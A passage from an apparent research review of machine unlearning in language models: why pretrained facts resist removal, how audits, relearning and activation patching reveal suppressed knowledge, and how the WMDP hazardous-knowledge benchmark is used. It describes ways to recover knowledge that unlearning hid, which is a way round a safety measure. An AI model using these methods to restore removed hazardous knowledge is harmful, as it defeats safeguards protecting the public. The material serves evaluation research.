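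These curves show how fast the models forgot, without holding the damage to other knowledge fixed. They also come from questions about pictures, which a model can fail because it no longer recognises the picture. After RMU, Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about real subjects fell from 89% to 2% when the question came with a picture, but only from 86% to 84% when it gave the name instead. The model learned the invented people's faces recently, so the link from face to name may break first.

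In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-1.5-13B about 100 invented people, then removed its knowledge of 50 of them. In a separate experiment, they removed its knowledge of 20 celebrities it already knew well. Removing the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%. Removing the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%. They suggest that the celebrities were hard to remove alone because the model had learned how they relate to other people and things.

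A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but removing the celebrities may also have changed far more of the weights, since Kawakami and colleagues mention LoRA only for the invented people. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In another of their tests, the model's MMBench score fell from 75.1 to 71.1 when gradient ascent updated both the language model and the layer that passes image information to it, but to 48.8 when it updated only the language model. Removing fine-tuned knowledge can also do serious damage. When the 50 invented people were removed in five batches of ten, the model lost almost all of its general ability.

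### A proof that removal must cost something

Chew and colleagues also prove a result about how removing some knowledge affects other knowledge. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights after pretraining, $s_{\text{target}}$ a score for the knowledge to remove and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ a score for other knowledge. Unlearning succeeds if it brings the target score down to a threshold $\tau$, so the amount of forgetting required is $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$.

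If the model learned the target in fine-tuning, a developer can undo the fine-tuning and return to $\theta_0$, which never knew it. Compared with $\theta_0$, this costs nothing. If the model learned the target in pretraining, successful unlearning has a cost $C$, the amount by which $s_{\text{heldout}}$ falls. For any unlearned weights in the region around $\theta_0$,

$$C \ge \frac{\gamma\,(\mu\gamma - 2K\varepsilon_0)}{2K^2}.$$

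The constants come from three assumptions:

- Moving the weights a distance $d$ changes the target score by at most $Kd$. Forgetting therefore requires a move of at least $\gamma/K$.
- The model is already nearly as good as it can be on other knowledge, so a small move improves that knowledge by at most about $\varepsilon_0 d$.
- Every move also carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$ on other knowledge, whatever its direction.

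The cost is then at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 d$, and substituting the smallest possible move, $\gamma/K$, gives the bound. It is positive only if

$$\gamma > \frac{2K\varepsilon_0}{\mu}.$$

For example, with $K = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.4. If the target score falls by 1, the lower bound on the damage from forgetting is 0.15. If it falls by 0.3, the bound is −0.0075, so forgetting may do no damage.

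The proof relies mainly on the penalty, which represents entanglement by assuming that every possible change to the weights harms other knowledge. A model with billions of weights may well have some directions in which the weights can change with little effect on that knowledge. Even one such direction brings $\mu$ close to zero and makes the threshold enormous. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that their result depends on it.

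The result for fine-tuned knowledge is also weaker than it looks, because undoing the fine-tuning removes everything the model learned from it. In TOFU, this would delete the authors meant to be kept along with the rest, and it counts as effortless only because the comparison is with a model that was never trained on any of them. By the same reasoning, removing a pretrained fact is effortless if the developer saved a copy of the model from before it was trained on that fact. Still, a small change to the weights can reverse recent fine-tuning while preserving older knowledge, and methods that reverse training may make part of that change.

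### What else differs between the two kinds of fact

In most of these comparisons, the pretrained facts are real, learned early, repeated often and connected to many other facts, while the fine-tuned facts are invented, learned last, repeated a few times and isolated. Any of these differences could explain the results.

Whether a fact is invented probably matters little in itself. Krishnan and colleagues put invented biographies into the pretraining data, and some of the facts were still hard to remove. But invented facts usually appear less often in training than real ones. A celebrity appears in thousands of documents, while a TOFU author appears in a hundred or so question-answer pairs, counting repeats.

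Models may also memorise the invented facts less well to begin with, since they learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two benchmarks of invented people with pictures, one of which supplied the people in PULSE. The fine-tuned models often failed to reproduce personal details exactly, and they gave the invented people's names much lower probabilities than the original model gave to the names of 20 public figures. A collapse in the first epoch may therefore reflect weak memorisation. Weak memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the PULSE result, because the model answered about 77% of the questions about invented people correctly before unlearning.

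*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) measured how much of a model's accuracy could be recovered after unlearning. For three sets of facts from pretraining, the figure was at least 88% with every method. For the birth years of invented people, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, it was below 35% with two of the three methods. That is close to the 31% accuracy that a model without this knowledge could reach, so these two methods may have removed the birth years. However, a random birth year is connected to almost nothing else, and this isolation could explain the result just as well as fine-tuning does. Deeb and Roger also tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

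Pretrained facts are learned earlier, so they are subject to a selection effect that fine-tuned facts are not. If a model still knows a fact at the end of pretraining, the fact either persisted through a lot of unrelated training or appeared often enough for the model to relearn it. DUET and PULSE strengthen this effect by choosing pretrained facts that the model could already answer questions about.

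### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes by adding text about invented people throughout a pretraining dataset and varying one factor at a time. The numbers below are only examples.

| Group | When the model reads about them | Appearances per person | Links to other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Throughout pretraining | 64 | None |
| Late | Last quarter of pretraining | 64 | None |
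| Fine-tuned | After pretraining | 64 | None |
| Frequent | Throughout pretraining | 256 | None |
| Connected | Throughout pretraining | 64 | Relatives, employers and events |
| Real | Throughout pretraining | 64 | None |

The last group would be obscure real people, with every other mention of them deleted from the collection. The researchers would use the same number of wordings for every group and update the same weights in every unlearning run. They would then compare the trade-off curves twice, once for everyone and once for only the people whose details the model gave with equal confidence before unlearning.

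If the late and fine-tuned groups were equally easy to remove, and both easier than the baseline, recency would be the likely cause. If the fine-tuned group were easier to remove than the late group, something about fine-tuning itself would matter, such as its question-and-answer format. If only the connected group were hard to remove, the apparent effect of pretraining would mostly be due to entanglement.

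*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) already provides much of what this experiment needs. Wei and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted biographies, book passages and other texts at random places in the training data, between 0 and 256 times each, and trained matching models without the insertions. The matching models can serve as references for complete removal, and Wei and colleagues offer the whole set for research on unlearning.

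Their results already show why the other differences need controlling. The same number of copies left a weaker memory when the text collection was larger, so the count alone doesn't determine how well a model memorises a text. Wording matters too, since the 8-billion-parameter model was better at giving details from a name alone if it had read many paraphrases of a biography instead of many identical copies. Fame mattered less than the researchers expected. With the number of copies fixed, only the larger model memorised passages from popular books better than passages from unpopular ones, and the difference was slight.

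In the most relevant runs, Wei and colleagues varied when the texts appeared in pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter model no longer retained the texts at the end if they appeared only in the first quarter. It retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. These runs measured accidental loss rather than deliberate removal, but they count against the idea that learning a fact early is enough to establish it firmly. In the proposed experiment, a group that appeared only early in pretraining would leave almost nothing to remove, so researchers can't fully separate the effect of learning a fact early from that of encountering it again later.

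## Whether removed knowledge is gone or only unspoken

Most experiments on stickiness score only what a model writes, so they can't distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge. If unlearning suppresses sticky facts more often than it removes them, these experiments understate how much facts differ in their resistance to removal.

### Three standards for deletion

A claim that a model has lost a fact can mean three things, each stricter than the one before:

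1. The model doesn't answer the tested question correctly.
2. The model doesn't reveal the fact in any format, including reworded questions, reversed questions, multiple choice and passages to complete.
3. The model's weights hold no more of the fact than those of a model that never saw it.

Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model shows how a fact can pass the first and fail the second. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, asked the model who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, and it replied that the series has no such character. When they asked who Albus Dumbledore is, it replied that he is the headmaster of Hogwarts.

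A model could also keep a fact in its weights that no prompt brings out. Deeb and Roger define removal in a way that covers this case. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Suppose the training text had said 1949 instead, and a developer had then run the same unlearning. If the fact is gone, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which year the text gave. Formally,

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

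where $Y$ is the answer in the training text, $\theta$ is the trained weights and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If both years were equally likely and someone could read the right one from the weights 90% of the time, the weights would still hold at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to choose between them. The definition works only for answers that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

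Even if a model's weights are close to those of a model that never saw the fact, that can't prove which data the model learned from. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can produce practically identical weights.

### Asking in other ways

Chen and colleagues built a framework for auditing unlearned models against the stricter standard of not revealing the removed knowledge in any format. It combines three benchmarks, six unlearning algorithms, several audits that change the prompt, and one that alters the model's hidden states. The table gives ROUGE scores for some of their models, and its last column shows the highest score from any audit.

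| Model and unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning, plain question | After unlearning, best audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 real people, refusal training | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 real people, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.538 |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 real people, NPO | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.941 |
| Llama 2 7B, 10 TOFU authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.304 |

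Refusal training had only suppressed the facts about real people, since the score returned to its original level. NPO didn't lower the score even on plain questions about them. On the invented TOFU authors, however, NPO lowered the score a great deal, and the audits recovered little.

Some of these increases may overstate how much the models still know. For the Harry Potter test, Chen and colleagues kept only 35 questions, chosen because the original and unlearned models differed on them. Almost any new prompt is likely to improve a model's score on questions it has just failed. They also drew 50 answers to each question and recorded the best one, which raised the average for the TOFU model in the table to 0.50. A model that had never read about TOFU's fictional authors might also do fairly well with 50 guesses at, say, a father's occupation.

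The prompt can also supply information. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an audit that adds 100 specially chosen tokens to each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about 1,500 bits. They estimate that encoding 55% of the answers to a multiple-choice test of nearly 1,300 questions would take about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore hold that many answers, but this doesn't show that it did, particularly as the earlier researchers had chosen it using fewer than ten questions.

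In one experiment, a string chosen with the help of a model that had memorised the test raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, with no unlearning involved. The string may have carried answers, or it may just have made the model better at multiple choice. Either way, a similar rise in a model that had undergone unlearning wouldn't prove that a suppressed fact had returned.

The result also depends on the answer format. On one unlearned model, this kind of audit reached 53.9% when the model picked a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for every format side by side.

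### Looking inside the model

Researchers have found across many models and methods that a little further training restores much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Xu, Yue and colleagues looked for signs inside a model that would predict this recovery in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025). They call forgetting reversible if further training undoes it, and catastrophic if unlearning also destroys knowledge the model was meant to keep. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

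They compared the original, unlearned and retrained models with four diagnostics:

- PCA similarity finds the direction in which a layer's hidden states vary most, and measures how far that direction has turned.
- PCA shift measures how far the average hidden state has moved along the layer's two main directions.
- CKA measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to one another. It is 1 if the pattern is identical.
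- Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

They summarise the shifts in one number, the mean PCA distance. If layer $i$ has moved by $a_i$ and $b_i$ along its two main directions, the mean over $L$ layers is

$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}.$$

The main experiment used gradient ascent to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, an open model, in 100 successive requests. Only the size of the unlearning steps differed between runs. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

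| Unlearning step size | Forget accuracy: unlearned, then retrained | Retain accuracy: unlearned, then retrained | Mean PCA distance: unlearned, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8%, 80.8% | 14.4%, 65.2% | 9.6, 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1%, 80.0% | 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0%, 2.1% | 0.0%, 1.8% | 133, 105 |

All three models looked ruined after unlearning, but two recovered. The PCA distance predicted which ones would, at about 10 for the two that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't. However, the distance reflected how badly each model was damaged. The model that never recovered the forget set had also lost the retain set, so unlearning hadn't removed only the targeted knowledge.

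The recovered forget scores are also hard to interpret, because the further training used the forget set itself. In two runs the final accuracy was higher than the original, so at least some of the recovered accuracy must have come from new learning. The retain scores are better evidence of suppression, because they returned almost to their original level even though the further training didn't include the retain set. However, much of what it takes to predict those texts is probably general knowledge of language and code.

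Xu and colleagues found one case of non-catastrophic forgetting that they describe only as "seemingly irreversible". A method that changes only the most influential weights lowered forget accuracy to 37.8%, and further training on other data raised it only to 46.9%. Retain accuracy fell to 55.9% and then rose to 58.3%. The PCA distance on the forget set was 11.8, almost the same as in a run that recovered completely, so predicting recovery from this distance also requires considering the method and the data used for retraining.

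Unlearning can rearrange a model's hidden states without removing what they encode, and two of the four diagnostics do poorly at detecting the knowledge itself. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) compared 30 models that had learned the TOFU facts with 30 that hadn't. They calculated how often each measure would correctly rank a random pair of models, one from each group. Guessing would score 0.5. Their version of CKA scored 0.648 and Fisher information scored 0.712.

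Their own measure scored 0.971. It runs the original model on a question, replaces the hidden states at one layer with those of another model, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the replacements lack the fact, the correct answer becomes less likely. Let $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ be the fall in the answer's log-probability with layer-$l$ states from a model that never saw the fact, and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ the fall with states from the unlearned model. The score is

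$$S = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}} \, c_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}, \qquad c_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}} \text{ limited to between 0 and 1},$$

summed over the layers where the reference makes a noticeable difference. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model carries no more of it than the reference.

In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", the reference's states lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30 at one layer, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The overall score was 0.21. A simpler technique, which reads the answer directly from the unlearned model's hidden states, gave 0.80, which would have made the fact look mostly gone.

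This measure comes closer than the others to testing for removal, because it compares the model with one that never saw the facts. It can still miss knowledge in the weights that the question doesn't bring into the hidden states. Lee, Kim and Jo tested it only on TOFU, where fine-tuning supplied the facts.

### Why fast relearning isn't enough

Another approach is to measure how quickly a model relearns the forget set. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, start from the observation that a model trained on relevant data usually learns a related task faster, even if its initial accuracy is no better. Their measure adds up the model's excess error during relearning:

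$$D = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left(E_t - E_{\min}\right).$$

The delay is the sum of $E_t - E_{\min}$ over the relearning steps, where $E_t$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps and $E_{\min}$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. Suppose two models start with an error of 0.9 and can reach 0.1. If the first has errors of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its delay is 1.3. If the second has errors of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its delay is 2.2. Both models would have scored the same on a test taken before relearning.

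The usual argument from fast relearning to hidden knowledge has two premises:

1. The unlearned model regains the fact after little further training.
2. A model whose weights held nothing of the fact would need much more training.

If an unlearned model relearns a fact faster than a model that never knew it, the unlearned model still held something of the fact. Researchers have to measure both models, because any capable model can quickly learn a short fact stated in its new training data. Deeb and Roger point out that tests of relearning time lack a reliable baseline for how fast a model without the knowledge learns.

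Experiments on image classifiers show how much this control can matter. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) removed one class of picture from a classifier, then made a small update to the classifier's final layer without using any real pictures. It updated classifiers trained from scratch without that class in the same way. The table gives average accuracy on the missing class for two collections of pictures.

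| Classifier | CIFAR-10: before update | CIFAR-10: after update | CIFAR-100: before update | CIFAR-100: after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 0.0% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Unlearned by training on the other classes | 0.0% | 32.0% | 0.1% | 33.5% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 1.0% | 75.0% |
| Unlearned with Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 97.1% |

On CIFAR-100, a classifier that had never seen the class could "recover" it almost half the time, presumably because features learned from other classes also help to identify it. Features learned from lions and tigers, for example, probably help with leopards. Dehghani and colleagues therefore count only recovery beyond that of this control. Bad Teacher's 97.1% is evidence of residue because it is far above the control. The model unlearned by training on the other classes recovered the class only 33.5% of the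 time, less than the control, so its result isn't evidence of residue.

Image generators give mixed results under the same kind of comparison. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned models relearned less than the control on handwritten digits but more on photographs of celebrities.

Lee, Kim and Jo gave the same brief further training to unlearned language models and to a control model that had never seen the facts. They then scored how similar the gains were, with 1 meaning equal gains. When they measured gains with ROUGE, the average score was 0.20. A single model with that score would have gained about nine times as much as the control. This supports the claim that unlearning leaves hidden knowledge behind, although some of the gain may be ordinary fluency that unlearning had damaged and the training restored. When they measured gains by the probability of a reworded answer, the average was 0.90,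 which would mean the gains differed by only about a fifth. The two averages cover partly different sets of models, because which models counted as unlearned depended on the metric.

Slow relearning is no proof of removal either. Tran and Woo show that, for a simple bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent, the delay is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\left(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}_{\min}\right),$$

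where $\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}_{\min}$ is the excess loss before relearning, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the steepest and shallowest curvatures of the loss. The ratio of curvatures describes how awkward the model is to train, and a developer could increase it without removing anything. Tran and Woo designed an unlearning method to increase the delay, but a model that had really lost the material should learn it about as fast as one that never had it. Deeb and Roger tested a different method meant to hinder later training, and they recovered about as much accuracy as they got from training the original model.

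### What a sound test needs

The new training should leave out the facts used in the test. Deeb and Roger split the forget set into five parts of 157 facts each, trained the unlearned model on four parts, and tested it on the fifth. If the facts are independent, training on four parts can't teach the model the fifth, so any improvement on the fifth must come from undoing a general tendency to withhold this kind of answer.

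It is hard to guarantee that held-out facts are independent of the facts used in training. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy also improved on held-out questions, although the model couldn't have known anything about these people. The questions must have contained patterns that gave away answers. A sound test therefore needs both held-out facts and a model that never saw the material.

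It also needs the original model, to show how much there was to recover. Let $A_{\text{orig}}$, $A_{\text{unl}}$ and $A_{\text{never}}$ be the accuracies of the original, unlearned and never-trained models on the held-out facts, after the same further training. The share of knowledge that remained is then roughly

$$\frac{A_{\text{unl}} - A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{never}}}.$$

With accuracies of 80% for the original model, 70% for the unlearned model and 30% for the never-trained model, the share of knowledge kept is (70 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 0.8. Dividing 70 by 80 would give 0.88, but the same method would give the never-trained model a share of 0.38, even though it never learned the material.

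When a test finds no remaining knowledge, researchers must also show that it could have found some. Deeb and Roger checked their test by teaching a model invented birth years while only the first half of its layers could change, then unlearning them while only the second half could, so the birth years had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and training on other birth years brought it back to 83%, so the test found facts known to be there. They warn that it could still miss facts if unlearning had suppressed each one in a different part of the model.

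The most expensive requirement is a baseline model that never saw the material. For facts from pretraining, this would have to be something like the matched models in *Hubble* or a model trained on filtered text. Researchers could then measure how quickly it learns those facts.

### Are sticky facts the ones most often mistaken for deleted?

The clearest evidence that models can retain frequently mentioned facts they no longer state comes from Krishnan and colleagues. Their models stopped answering questions about frequently and rarely mentioned people to almost the same extent, but could still complete more of the biographies of the frequently mentioned people. A developer who tested only with questions would have overestimated how much was removed, especially for those people.

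The auditing results support the same conclusion, since Chen and colleagues recovered much more about real celebrities than about invented authors. They suggest that unlearning worked better on the invented authors because it used the exact questions and answers the model had learned from, whereas for the celebrities it used only biographical texts. The difference may therefore reflect the data available for unlearning as much as how firmly the model had learned the facts.

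Models still openly state many of the facts that resist removal. After NPO, Llama still answered direct questions about celebrities, so nobody would have thought those facts were deleted. Only facts the model has stopped stating can be mistaken for deleted ones. It would be useful to know what share of these a controlled test recovers, reported separately for frequent and rare facts. Krishnan and colleagues' group averages suggest that the share is higher for frequent facts, but averages don't show whether the particular facts missing in one test were recovered in the other.

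Measuring that share is hardest for the most famous facts. A model that had never read a sentence naming France's capital could probably still work it out from texts about the country's parliament, ministries and embassies. It might give the answer after very little training, so the same result in an unlearned model would be weak evidence of what was left in its weights.

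## What this implies for removing dangerous knowledge

Developers most want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The four proposed causes of stickiness have conflicting implications for how hard this is. Specialist details about weapons are probably rare in pretraining text, and rare facts tend to be easier to remove. But these details belong to fields such as virology and computer security, which a useful model has to know something about, and removing details that are entangled with knowledge worth keeping can damage that knowledge too.

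The experiments that varied the frequency or phrasing of facts used capital cities, authors and invented people, so we need an argument that their results also apply to dangerous knowledge. Much of the evidence for testing that argument comes from a single benchmark.

### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The set has 4,157 questions in one version of the paper and 3,668 in another.

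Publishing questions about how to make weapons would spread the knowledge that unlearning aims to contain, so WMDP tests related expert-level knowledge, such as advanced virology. General facts, such as what mitochondria do, should stay in the model. The benchmark leaves out the most hazardous information because Li and colleagues assumed that a model without the expert-level knowledge would lack that too. To check this, they withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

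For unlearning, the researchers used biology papers and cybersecurity documents as the forget set, rather than the questions. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their method, which one version of the paper calls CUT, is an early form of RMU. It pushes hidden states in the direction that separates a prompt describing the model as a novice from one describing it as an expert, rather than toward a random vector. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

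Researchers still use WMDP to compare methods. *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, August 2026) introduced ADU, a method that looks for places where the model's attention layers refer back to earlier sensitive words, then trains small adapters to weaken those connections. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25 in every column. The Zephyr and Yi results come from the 2024 paper and the others from the 2026 one.

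| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Before unlearning | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | Before unlearning | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Before unlearning | 71.86 | 45.37 | 68.16 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | RMU | 39.55 | 31.75 | 53.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | ADU | 27.32 | 27.97 | 62.84 |
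| Qwen3-14B | Before unlearning | 76.07 | 50.98 | 75.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | ADU | 29.40 | 29.12 | 70.91 |

ADU brought Llama's biology score almost down to chance, but it also lowered its MMLU score by about 5 points and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 67.83 to 58.82. Mathematics has little to do with virology or hacking, so some of the damage must be too general to come from entanglement with nearby science.

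The table doesn't show steady progress since 2024. CUT lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only 1.5 points, while RMU lowered Llama's by almost 15 and left more biology knowledge in the model. The models and settings differ, and RMU was a rival method in the later comparison, so the researchers may have tuned it less carefully than their own. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), from November, also reports lower WMDP scores than RMU, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Its experiments used Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, which are far less capable than the models that cause the most concern.

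### What a score near chance shows

If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score on four-option questions is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

By this formula, Llama could answer about 62% of the biology questions without guessing before ADU and 3% afterwards. Even the 3% is uncertain, because on 1,520 biology questions, the number in the longer version of WMDP, a model that answered at random would usually score between about 23% and 27%.

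A score near chance therefore shows that the model does little better than guessing when tested in this format, but not that its weights have lost the knowledge. ADU doesn't change the feed-forward layers, which earlier research suggests store many facts. Chen and colleagues also put the original model's signals back into the connections that ADU had weakened. This raised the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores from 27.65 to 47.23, about 63% of the way back to the original 58.62. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen connections raised it only to 28.82.

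This suggests suppression, but not conclusively, because the restored signals came from the original model and may have carried some of the missing knowledge. The result does show that the rest of the unlearned model could still turn those signals into correct answers.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that CUT removes knowledge from a model. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the hidden states of models unlearned with CUT, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But CUT works by disrupting hidden states, so the classifiers could fail even if the knowledge remains in the weights. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that CUT doesn't prevent a model from relearning the material if its weights are public. In the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed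 makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires this strict standard, whereas suppression may be enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text.

A high score is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a model can know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan, so Llama's score of 72% doesn't show that it is dangerous.

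### How much of WMDP is ordinary science

Some of the questions test knowledge that has many legitimate uses. About 23% of the biology questions concern viral vectors, modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy. Background knowledge makes up 13% of the cybersecurity questions, and general knowledge makes up 32% of the chemistry questions.

After CUT, Zephyr scored nearly as well as before on MMLU's college biology section, but its score on introductory virology fell sharply. A fall in the WMDP biology score therefore partly measures a loss of ordinary virology. The 122 private questions support the claim that WMDP scores track more sensitive knowledge, but they don't show that unlearning removed only dangerous knowledge, because a method that damaged virology as a whole would lower scores on both the public and private questions.

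### An argument from the four causes

The evidence on stickiness suggests the following argument about dangerous knowledge:

1. The specialist details that someone would need to cause serious harm appear rarely in pretraining text and in few wordings.
2. Details that are rare, seldom rephrased and weakly memorised are relatively easy to remove.
3. These details rest on common, much-rephrased science that the model must keep, and removing them damages the part of that science closest to them.
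4. A dangerous capability usually combines many facts with the skill to use them, so removing some of the facts may leave much of the capability.

If all four premises are true, developers can use unlearning to remove specific details from a model, with some loss of legitimate scientific knowledge, but they can't rely on it to remove a dangerous capability. Some of the premises are much better supported than others.

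### Are hazardous details rare?

It seems obvious that few web pages explain how to make a weapon, but none of the frequency studies described earlier counted hazardous topics.

The best objection to the premise is that many WMDP questions may test knowledge that isn't especially rare. Before any fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 0.051 on the rarest facts in UNLamb but answered an estimated 62% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Choosing an answer is easier than producing one, and WMDP's wrong options may sometimes give the right one away, but the gap seems too large for these differences alone to explain. Li and colleagues also say that some of the biology topics consist mainly of information that a person with little skill could find through routine online sources.

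WMDP deliberately leaves out the most sensitive details, and those could still be rare. Information can also be easy to find without appearing often, since one well-indexed page is enough. But the models did about as well on the 122 private questions, which cover more sensitive knowledge, as on the public ones, so there is no sign that they had learned that knowledge less well. However, 122 questions are too few to detect a difference of several points.

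The premise is plausible but unmeasured. Researchers could check it more directly by counting relevant passages in an open dataset such as Dolma.

### Details that a model can work out again

The second premise has reasonable support from experiments on ordinary facts. The evidence is better for rarity than for weak memorisation.

The strongest objection is that a model may be able to infer a missing detail from the knowledge that remains, just as it can infer that Camila is Wyatt's mother from facts about the rest of the family. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that reconstructs a security exploit from basic programming concepts. If a model can do this, removing the detail achieves little, even when it is easy to remove.

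This objection applies much better to some details than to others. A weakness in a program follows from its code, so a model that understands the code may find the weakness without having read about it. But the outcome of a laboratory experiment often doesn't follow from general principles, and people had to discover it by trial and error, so a model that has lost such a result may be unable to derive it.

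The reply therefore holds for nearly arbitrary details. None of these studies measured what share of hazardous details are like this, and that share should shrink as models get better at reasoning. Removing a detail may work on today's model but fail on a more capable one that can infer it.

### The science next to the hazard

The experiments on phrasing give good reason to doubt that removal must damage nearby science. Unlearning was generally most selective when the retained facts had several phrasings and the targeted facts had only one. If dangerous details are rare and rest on textbook science that thousands of authors have explained in their own words, the situation is much the same, and that science should be well protected when the details are removed.

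The WMDP results suggest that the objection holds for basic science but not for the specialist fields between basic science and the dangerous knowledge. General biology largely survived CUT, while introductory virology did not. Virology is closer to the forget set in subject, which exposes it to more damage, and it presumably appears less often in training data than general biology, which leaves it less protected.

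Part of the damage may also come from the choice of retain set. Wikitext covers general topics, so it contains little that would help preserve the model's knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues had collected more specialised retain sets, but CUT performed better without them, because text too similar to the forget set could teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. This suggests that choosing the retain set more carefully wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, although a better method might make use of the specialised text.

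None of these experiments directly measured how entangled hazardous topics are. Wybitul and colleagues came closest by separating biology as a whole from other subjects, which they found reduced collateral damage. They didn't try to separate the dangerous parts of biology from the rest, which is the separation that matters here and is probably much harder.

Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge because the same fact is both, which is known as the dual-use problem. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Even a perfectly precise unlearning method would have to keep or remove such a fact for vaccine researchers and attackers alike.

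Barez and colleagues add that safety may depend on dual-use knowledge. A model that has lost detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect similar flaws, including in code it writes. A model with no knowledge of a hazard might also fail to detect that a question is leading toward it.

### Capabilities made from many facts

Unlearning methods remove the content of a forget set, which works best when the unwanted knowledge has clear boundaries. Barez and colleagues describe increasingly difficult targets. The easiest is a specific piece of training data, such as a person's address. General knowledge spread across many documents is harder, and knowledge whose danger depends on the user's purpose is harder still. The hardest targets are capabilities that come from combining knowledge with skills such as reasoning, because they can't be traced to particular documents. Barez and colleagues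 conclude that unlearning is better suited to privacy requests than to controlling dangerous capabilities. They base this on an argument about what capabilities are and report no new experiments.

WMDP illustrates the distinction. Nearly half of its cybersecurity questions require a model to interpret program code or network data. Answering them takes a general ability to read code, which programmers want a model to have.

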